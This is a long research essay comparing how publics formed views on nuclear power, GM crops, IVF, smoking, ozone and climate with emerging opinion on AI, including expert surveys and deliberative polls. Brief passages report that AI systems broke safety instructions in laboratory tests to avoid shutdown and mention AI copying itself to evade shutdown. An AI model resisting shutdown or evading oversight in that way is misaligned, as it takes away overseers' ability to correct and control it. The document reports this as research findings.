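Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. Bergenäs (2009), in *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*, explains that all three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. Two would first let the country expand from six reactors to as many as twelve, while the third would close the existing six within ten years. Kireev, in *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*, reports that the two slower options received 18.9 and 39.1 percent of the vote and the ten-year closure received 38.7 percent. So 58 percent of voters chose a phase-out that allowed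 more reactors first. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memo from early April, described the result as a wide margin in favor of expansion.

Sweden's parliament took the referendum as a vote for a phase-out and set a deadline of 2010. In 1988 the government planned the first closures for 1995 and 1996, but a new government dropped the plan three years later after industry and unions objected to the cost. Sweden closed two reactors, in 1999 and 2005, and in 2009 the government abandoned the phase-out. The prime minister, Fredrik Reinfeldt, said he didn't feel bound by a vote that gave no guidance on how to replace the electricity. By then 62 percent of Swedes supported nuclear power and 19 percent opposed it.

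The Austrian vote had some legal advantages over Sweden's. Austrians answered a yes-or-no question about one plant, whereas Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power indefinitely had no option to vote for. Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998) notes that the Austrian vote was binding, while Sweden's was only advisory. The two-thirds requirement protected the Austrian result the one time a majority in parliament wanted to reopen the question.

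But dependence on the technology was probably even more important. Austria had never drawn electricity from Zwentendorf, so keeping the plant closed meant writing off its cost, which Zwentendorf's *After the referendum* puts at about 14 billion schillings (roughly €1 billion). Sweden got 42 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2008. A binding referendum might have delayed the Swedish reversal, but a law that threatens nearly half of a country's electricity will always have powerful opponents. This suggests that a refusal of AI systems is much more likely to last if it comes before hospitals, banks and offices have rebuilt their work around them.

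### What happened when Britons studied GM crops?

European opposition to GM food grew between 1996 and 1999, according to the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, point out that Britain and other countries were still dealing with "mad cow" disease at the time, which had damaged trust in official advice about food. By 2010, only about a quarter of EU citizens thought their country should encourage GM food. Concern may have faded since then. About two-thirds of Europeans told the Eurobarometer in 2010 that they worried about GM ingredients, while in 2019 only about a quarter picked them from a list of food risks. The change in the question probably explains much of that drop.

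In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a six-week national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. About 20,000 people attended open meetings, more than 600 of which were run by local groups, and people returned 36,553 feedback forms. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54 percent of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in the country and only 2 percent would accept them in any circumstances.

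Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, so people who already felt strongly were more likely to take part. A trade group for the GM companies claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the forms, as the journalist Michael McCarthy reported at the time. The debate's chairman rejected the claim. The organizers had foreseen that the meetings might attract an unrepresentative crowd, so they also set up ten groups, with 77 members in all, chosen to reflect the population. According to the Open University, these groups excluded people who already knew a lot about GM or were involved in the controversy.

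Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject on their own, using the official materials and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they learned. They filled in the same questionnaire at the start of each meeting. At first they were mostly uncertain, and more open to possible benefits than people at the public meetings. By the second meeting their attitudes had hardened. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the organizers' conclusion that the more people chose to discover about GM, the surer they were that nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health.

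This evidence is interesting but limited. The groups were a check on whether the public meetings were typical, and no comparison group answered the questionnaire twice without doing any research, so some of the hardening could have come from that summer's news. People also chose much of their own reading, so they may have come across more alarming articles than reassuring ones. A sample of 77 people is too small to estimate how large the change would be across a country.

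A representative survey of the public showed milder opinions than the forms. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the forms with the answers of 1,363 people interviewed in person shortly after the debate. The survey found plenty of outright opposition but also a lot of ambivalence. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85 percent of this sample thought too little was known about long-term health effects, while 56 percent thought GM crops could benefit people in developing countries and 45 percent thought they could benefit consumers.

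Opinion in the small groups probably matured somewhat, since their members moved from having no view to having one they could explain. Most of the country never went through that process and seems to have stayed between worry and indifference. The government hadn't promised to follow the results. The next March it approved one type of GM maize in principle, though the company that made it soon gave up on growing it in Britain.

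### Does knowing more make people more favorable?

Scientists and officials have often assumed that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, and Austria's information evenings were based on the same assumption. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy* supports this view, reporting that the more Americans know about nuclear energy, the more they favor it. But the groups in "GM Nation?" became less favorable to genetic modification as they learned more about it.

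*Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Nick Allum and colleagues, combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who did better on science quizzes were slightly more positive about science. The link was small and varied more between technologies than between countries, so teaching people more science would be unlikely to settle many arguments about a particular technology. As with AI, the link may also run the other way, since people who already like science may learn more of it.

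In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues published *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most*. They asked people in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then tested them with true-or-false questions about science and genetics. The strongest opponents rated their own understanding highest and scored lowest. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change.

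This doesn't necessarily contradict "GM Nation?", where people became more opposed as they learned more, because nobody quizzed the 77 participants on genetics. Two weeks of newspaper clippings might have left them feeling better informed without teaching them much genetics. They may also have learned things a genetics quiz wouldn't measure, such as who had tested the crops and for how long. Someone who wrongly thinks ordinary tomatoes contain no genes can still reasonably ask who would pay if something went wrong.

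This is another reason not to rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge about AI. A slowdown that only made people feel more informed might make them more certain of their opinions without making those opinions better thought out.

### The quick acceptance of IVF

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England in July 1978, a few months before Austrians voted on Zwentendorf. Theologians and scientists had warned for years against IVF, in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, and many Americans in a 1969 Harris poll had called it contrary to God's will. Within weeks of Brown's birth, about 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of it. In 2024, 82 percent told Gallup that it was morally acceptable.

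The benefit was easy to see. Brown was a healthy baby whose parents had wanted a child for years, and before long many people knew a family like hers. The first GM foods offered shoppers very little, since most of the advantages went to farmers and seed companies. Eurobarometer surveys also found Europeans much more favorable to medical uses of genetic engineering than to GM food, although the techniques were similar. People seem to have considered what they would get in return for the risk, rather than simply reacting to genes or laboratories.

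Opinion on IVF matured in at least one respect, because fears about the babies' health could be checked against thousands and then millions of children. But acceptance of the treatment didn't settle whether destroying the leftover embryos is morally acceptable. Americans were close to evenly divided on that question in the same 2024 Gallup poll. Legislatures had to deal with it separately, and some took many years.

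### Why AI may not follow any of these patterns

Chatbots resemble IVF in that people can see the benefits for themselves. The danger from superintelligence is more like that of a reactor accident, which may never happen but would affect everyone if it did. People could therefore come to like the products while remaining hostile to AI companies' larger plans, or they could judge everything else about AI by their experience of the products.

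Borders also matter less for AI. Austria could keep reactors off its own soil, although it couldn't do much about those next door. The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021) reports that Chancellor Sebastian Kurz had tried and failed to persuade four nearby countries to give up nuclear power. A country that refused to develop frontier AI would find it harder to keep the technology out, because its citizens could still use foreign models over the internet.

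The biggest difference with AI is how fast the technology changes. The reactors that most Swedes wanted to phase out in 1986 were largely the same ones they were content to keep running in 2003, when they had 17 more years of operating records to judge them by. Someone who formed an opinion of AI by using ChatGPT in 2023 was judging a program that answered questions. By 2026, companies were selling agents that write software and carry out long tasks on their own, so even a well-considered opinion from 2023 may have been out of date.

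This reason to slow down doesn't apply to nuclear power or GM crops. If new models came less often, people would have longer to get to know each generation, and evidence about its effects would still be relevant when they discussed it. They could also concentrate on questions that change more slowly, such as who should be allowed to build superintelligence and who should be able to stop them. But a delay of a few weeks or months would be very short compared with these earlier debates. Twelve years after Chernobyl, most Swedes still wanted to phase out nuclear power.

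## How long does the public take to accept a scientific warning?

The debates over nuclear power and GM crops were mostly about whether to accept something new. Scientists have also warned the public about products it already used every day, such as cigarettes, spray cans and gasoline. These cases are a good test of how quickly people accept expert advice, because the warnings turned out to be right.

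Each warning has four important dates: when researchers published the first strong evidence, when most experts agreed, when most of the public accepted it, and when a government took binding action. They don't always come in that order.

| Warning | First strong evidence | Expert agreement | Acceptance by most Americans | Binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1950 | 1964 | 1960s | 1965 (US warning labels) |
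| CFC gases destroy ozone | 1974 | 1988 | No clear date | 1978 (US aerosol ban), 1987 (Montreal Protocol) |
| Burning fossil fuels warms the climate | 1938 | 1979 that it would, 1995 that it had begun | By 2001, but it slipped by 2010 | 1997 (Kyoto Protocol, which the US never ratified) |

Some of these dates are judgment calls. Consumers Union, for example, traces the evidence on smoking to the 1920s, when a British doctor reported that almost all the lung cancer patients he had seen were regular smokers.

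### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1950, research teams in Britain and the United States compared lung cancer patients with other patients and found more heavy smokers among those with cancer. By 1954, 82 percent of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, according to one poll. But in a Gallup poll that year, only 41 percent believed it, while 31 percent didn't and 26 percent didn't know.

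In 1964 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, published the conclusions of ten experts who had studied the evidence on smoking for 14 months. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* quotes their finding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. By January 1965, 62 percent of Americans supported warning labels on cigarette packs. Congress required them later that year, though the required warning was only that smoking "may be hazardous."

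The share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose gradually, from half in the 1960s to seven in ten in the 1970s and eight in ten in the 1980s, according to Gallup. Marist Poll describes public perception as having shifted almost overnight after the 1964 Surgeon General's report, which is too strong for beliefs about cancer. Behavior changed even more slowly, and the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 percent from 1944 to 1972.

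### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift upward for years until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom survives the reaction in which it destroys an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy thousands. Ozone screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. This was still a theory, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

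In December 1974, Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) recounts that American consumers boycotted the sprays in 1975, which pushed companies to bring out substitutes. The United States banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978, only four years after Molina and Rowland's first paper.

The predictions then became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

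Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was thinning by more than a third each spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole," and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural changes in the atmosphere had caused it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol anyway in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. According to a Macmillan textbook, Susan Solomon's definitive studies of the cause came out the next year.

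Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told a Senate committee that the treaty imposed real short-term costs to prevent dangers that rested on theories rather than proven facts. Acting early made sense because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so if governments had waited for proof, the damage would have continued long after they acted. Only a few companies made the gases. The Rapid Transition Alliance explains that DuPont, which produced a quarter of the world's supply, resisted at first but came to support the treaty, partly because the American ban had led it to develop alternatives that it could sell in Europe. The treaty also provided for regular scientific reviews, so negotiators didn't have to get the limits right the first time, and governments tightened them in 1990.

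Historians and campaigners disagree about how much the public contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Dialogue Earth cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone fourteenth among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half expressed serious concern. Craig, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, notes that the head of the American delegation credited public opinion as well as science. Both could be right about different periods. Consumers helped create the market for substitutes in the 1970s, but they weren't demanding a treaty in 1987. The Senate ratified the treaty unanimously, so it had proper authorization even though most Americans weren't seriously concerned about ozone.

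### Climate change

Guy Callendar, an English engineer, argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the planet. Few scientists believed him. By 1979, when the National Academy of Sciences asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney to assess the theory, most of the doubts had gone. Charney's group estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Scientists have since narrowed that range but haven't moved far from it.

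Most of the public heard about global warming only in the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure it wasn't a natural fluctuation. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that year to assess the research. In 1995 it concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate.

In 2001, 61 percent of Americans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming. In 2010, only 50 percent did, though scientists had become more certain. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities also found that the share who thought the world was warming at all fell from 71 percent in late 2008 to 57 percent in January 2010. Opinion has since recovered, and in recent surveys from the Yale series about 60 percent blame human activity, close to Gallup's 2001 figure.

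Public acceptance of a scientific warning can fall even as the evidence gets stronger. Americans were not much surer about climate change in 2010 than in 2001, so public understanding doesn't simply build up with time.

### Why some warnings take longer

How quickly the public accepts a warning depends partly on how easily people can see the harm. Newspapers could print satellite images of the ozone hole. The harm from smoking is harder to see because lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts, and many people know an old smoker who is healthy. Global warming is even harder to notice because the weather changes so much from day to day.

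How easily people can replace a harmful product matters at least as much, because they have a strong motive to doubt a warning when accepting it would be difficult or expensive. Families who gave up CFC sprays could buy roll-on deodorant. Smokers had nothing as good as a cigarette, and replacing fossil fuels meant replacing power stations, cars and furnaces.

Companies can also encourage doubt about a warning. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the tobacco industry paid for research and publicity that stressed whatever remained uncertain. A few of the scientists who helped the industry, including the physicist Frederick Seitz, later disputed the evidence on environmental dangers such as climate change. Companies can do this without lying, because every science has open questions they can publicize.

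Politicians' words and actions may explain the reversal on climate better than the science does. Robert Brulle and colleagues compared 74 surveys of Americans' concern about climate change, taken between 2002 and 2010, with several possible causes. Politicians' statements and votes and the state of the economy explained changes in concern much better than new scientific findings or extreme weather did.

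Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people reason in ways that protect their standing in their group, which he calls identity-protective reasoning. A shop owner in a conservative town could lose friends by accepting climate science, and her accepting it wouldn't change the climate. In a study published in 2012, Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 Americans on science and mathematics. The high scorers were more divided over climate change than the low scorers, with egalitarians more worried and people who favored hierarchy and individual freedom less worried. Overall, the high scorers weren't more worried than the low scorers. The study can't prove that people were protecting their identities, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more education would end the dispute.

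The psychologist Sander van der Linden is more hopeful. In his "gateway belief model," people who learn that experts agree become more likely to accept the danger, then worry more, and then support action. In a 2015 experiment with about 1,100 Americans, he and his colleagues told participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. Participants' estimates of expert agreement rose considerably, and their own belief and worry rose a little. Kahan objected that the message had done little more than teach people the 97 percent figure. In a 2024 test in 27 countries, learning about the consensus slightly increased belief and worry but did not increase support for public action.

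AI is a mixed case. People can see fraud committed with cloned voices, but nobody could observe the loss of control over a superintelligence until it happened. Frontier AI companies also have no substitute to sell in place of their best models, so they have less to gain from a limit than DuPont did. Political identity has been less of an obstacle so far, since majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast. That could change if one party made a slowdown its cause.

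### What do AI experts agree on?

The main difference from tobacco and climate is that AI experts haven't reached a consensus on the size of the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero.

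Most researchers are somewhere in between. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When respondents were asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent.

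These numbers aren't very firm. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they put the date at 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many AI researchers have half-formed views about the future too.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the extinction question produced similar answers, with medians of 5 or 10 percent. This makes it unlikely that one odd question produced the result,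 but all four versions could still have put the idea of extinction into people's heads.

An open question avoids this problem. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about malicious use. Only 0.1 percent of those asked the open question, or about four people, mentioned the public's lack of involvement in decisions about AI.

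Experts seem to agree more about harms short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low, however. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anyone.

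In one study, experts still disagreed widely about AI risk after eight weeks of reading and debate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, ran it in the spring of 2023 with 22 people. Half were concerned about AI and half were skeptical, and most of the skeptics were "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians had started to pay attention, not because of the debate.

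The participants understood each other's arguments well enough to summarize them. But the skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. The institute recruited people because they disagreed, so a typical group of experts might converge more.

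### The two scientific panels on AI

Before the mid-1980s, several governments and agencies published separate ozone assessments with conflicting conclusions. Robert Watson of NASA helped combine them into a single international assessment, which gave negotiators a common starting point. Two bodies are now trying to do something similar for AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, summarizes the evidence and leaves policy to governments. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) describes it as the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel that included nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

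The UN General Assembly appointed its own panel of 40 scientists and other experts the same month. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, and its first full report is due in 2027. The two bodies aren't entirely independent, because Yoshua Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least three other people worked on both.

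The UN panel's task is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and it gives no agreed probability of catastrophe. The panel agrees that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that AI systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Its members come from China, Russia and the United States. They said they broadly agreed with the findings, though none had to endorse every sentence.

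The best message about scientific consensus on AI that someone could honestly give the public is probably "Scientists from rival countries agree that we don't yet know how to control these systems." AI has no equivalent of "97 percent of experts agree," and a campaigner who invented one would soon lose people's trust. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol were in a similar position in 1987, when scientists could describe how the ozone layer might be damaged but couldn't say how bad the damage would be.

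### Is the public ahead of the experts?

Some of the public seems to be more worried about extinction than most researchers are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the risk before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who go to an event about existential risk aren't typical of the public, though. Most Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, but people can be concerned without thinking extinction is likely.

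Part of the public's worry about AI may come from the most outspoken experts rather than the typical ones. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument that experts' public statements can increase awareness of existential risks in particular. The public was slow to catch up with the experts on tobacco, but it may have accepted the warning of extinction from AI while experts are still divided on it.

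But the public is behind the experts on other questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert answered 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The public also expects slower progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2030 as the experts' median forecast, and 2037 as the public's, for when AI will reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. A person can therefore fear extinction more than the experts do and still expect fewer serious accidents and slower change.

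### What a slowdown could shorten

For the fastest of the three earlier warnings, a national ban on one use of the product came four years after the first paper. The ozone treaty took 13 years, and warning labels on cigarettes took 15. A slowdown among democracies might provide only one extra year.

A slowdown could, however, keep scientific assessments from going out of date so quickly, as it could with people's opinions. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, and its own report has quickly become outdated. In July, the panel reported a top score of 45 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. In November, Anthropic reported 74 percent for a new model that could use software tools.

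More time wouldn't by itself give scientists access to those models. The UN panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly receive whatever results the companies choose to share. Outside evaluators with real access could shorten the delay between a worrying result and the public learning of it, whether or not development slowed.

Some disagreements would probably outlast any slowdown governments are considering. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Watching the pace of progress for another year wouldn't settle that disagreement. More time wouldn't necessarily help the public either, because anyone with an interest in spreading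 doubt would have it too.

Legislators can act before experts agree on the odds, as the ozone negotiators did. They could set a limit with a review date, then loosen or tighten the limit as evidence came in. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, theory largely failed to persuade the skeptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Evaluators can look for such abilities in existing models, though some may appear only in more powerful ones.

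## What happens when citizens study and discuss AI before giving a view?

People who answer polls about AI have usually had little reason to study it first. To learn what they would think if they did, researchers can convene a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population and asked to deliberate. DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes these groups, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide, on all subjects. At least ten have discussed AI since 2022. Where organizers measured opinions before and after, participants mostly became more favorable to AI. However, they were discussing chatbots and public services, and organizers did not ask them whether companies should build superintelligence.

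### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll is a mini-public that organizers survey before and after balanced briefing and discussion, usually alongside a control group. The political scientist James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed the method in 1988. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes the usual procedure, and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, explain how it works online:

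1. Organizers draw a sample of the public, and everyone in it answers a confidential questionnaire.
2. The organizers invite some of these people to an event and keep others as a control group.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked for balance.
4. They spend a weekend discussing the proposals in small groups, to which the organizers assign them at random.
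5. Each group agrees on questions, and experts who disagree with each other answer them in front of everyone.
6. Participants and the control group fill in the questionnaire again.

Participants might change their minds because of that month's news, or because the first questionnaire got them thinking. The control group sees the same news and answers the same questions, so the effect of deliberating is

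(participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before).

If support for a law rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants and from 50 to 54 percent in the control group, deliberation added eight points.

The samples are often small. In October 2025 the Stanford lab held a national deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. For a random sample of 202 people who are evenly divided on a question, the margin of error is

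1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 202) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points. For the 52 people from Colorado, it is about 14 points.

The effect of deliberation has its own margin of error because it combines two changes. If people's first and second answers were as closely related as in Annenberg's survey, in which the same Americans answered twice, four months apart, an effect of less than about eight points in the national sample could be due to chance. In Colorado, the figure would be about 15 points. A poll of this size can detect a large swing in opinion but would probably miss a modest one. The Colorado law deals with software that makes predictions about people, such as patients or tenants, so even a large swing would reveal little about attitudes to frontier AI.

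### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and makes joint recommendations. Its members usually write their own proposals, while participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals that others wrote.

In November 2025, the University of Geneva and the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. 734 of the people who received a letter filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing to commit four days. The organizers then chose 40 of these volunteers by a lottery, weighted so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.

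On the first weekend, a professor explained how AI works, and two members of parliament talked about regulation and data security. Participants also questioned other speakers and worked in small groups to sort their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they cut these to five, split up to draft proposals on each, and then edited the wording together on a large screen, voting where they disagreed.

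The assembly's 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime. The members also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. In the exit survey, which 39 members completed, they reported on average a more favorable view of AI than they had started with. People can come to like a technology more and still want more rules for it. There was no control group, so something other than the assembly may have caused some of the shift in views.

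Other assemblies on AI have also accepted the technology and asked for more control over it. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes a 2023 assembly that Baobao Zhang worked on, in which 40 randomly selected Americans met by video for eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. Most participants wanted government agencies and courts, instead of developers, to decide who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

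A Belgian citizens' panel met from February to April 2024 and addressed its report to Belgian and European decision-makers. The report, on the website of Missions Publiques, an organization that runs citizens' debates, opens with a poem by Jonny, a panel member. He compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, writes that "a world without AI is gone," and asks the people in charge to choose well. Jonny was plainly worried, but he assumed that AI would be built.

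### Norwegians consider AI in public services

Assemblies are good at producing recommendations but seldom measure how opinions change. One of the best measurements comes from Norway, where researchers held two one-day deliberative polls in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The polls, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), asked whether the authorities should be open to using AI for three kinds of decision: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole.

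The paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average answers for 118 participants and 89 controls. The scale runs from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.9 |
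| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.8 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +1.0 |

An increase of almost a point is large for one day, and the control group hardly changed. The average participant went from mild opposition to mild support on parole, though it remained the least popular of the three uses.

Arnesen and colleagues emphasize that support grew after people had learned more about each use. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and such ratings are unreliable, as the research on GM food showed. The day also combined reading, conversation and answers from experts, so it is hard to tell which changed people's minds. Some participants may have been comparing AI with the existing system. Someone who learns how officials currently choose a town for a refugee family might well conclude that an algorithm could do it at least as well. People can't make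 that comparison for superintelligence, because there is no existing system for it to replace.

### What Meta's forums found

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has sponsored the largest deliberative polls on AI. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford and the Behavioral Insights Team, a research company, to bring together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of video discussions. Another 1,108 people served as controls. The participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, on questions such as whether they should tell users they are bots and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

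In all four countries, more participants thought afterward that AI had a positive impact. The table covers only participants, so to estimate the effect of deliberation, readers would have to subtract any change in the control groups.

| Country | Change in points | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | +4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Germany | +4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
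| Brazil | +4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

Participants also became more aware of some of chatbots' flaws. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points.

In *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, says she thinks participants' more positive view of AI shows the value of informed discussion. But people can become more positive about something without understanding it better. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, from about 60 to 71 percent, so some evidently tried one for the first time around the time of the forum. They may have become more positive about AI more because they enjoyed using a chatbot than because of the discussion.

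A second forum on AI, in October 2024, covered AI agents. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 others served as controls. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several of these countries again became much more positive about AI's benefits. Participants wanted agents to be open about what they were doing and to ask for consent. They learned some facts about AI but still struggled with technical ones, such as why AI systems make things up.

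Deliberation didn't increase agreement with every favorable claim about AI. In 2024, participants were less likely after deliberating to think AI would make people feel less lonely. In 2023, agreement with nearly the same claim had risen in all four countries, though only by a tenth of a point in Brazil. The two forums involved different countries and different products, so the contrast has no simple explanation.

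In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents at a forum that Stanford organized with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

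### An evening at Harvard

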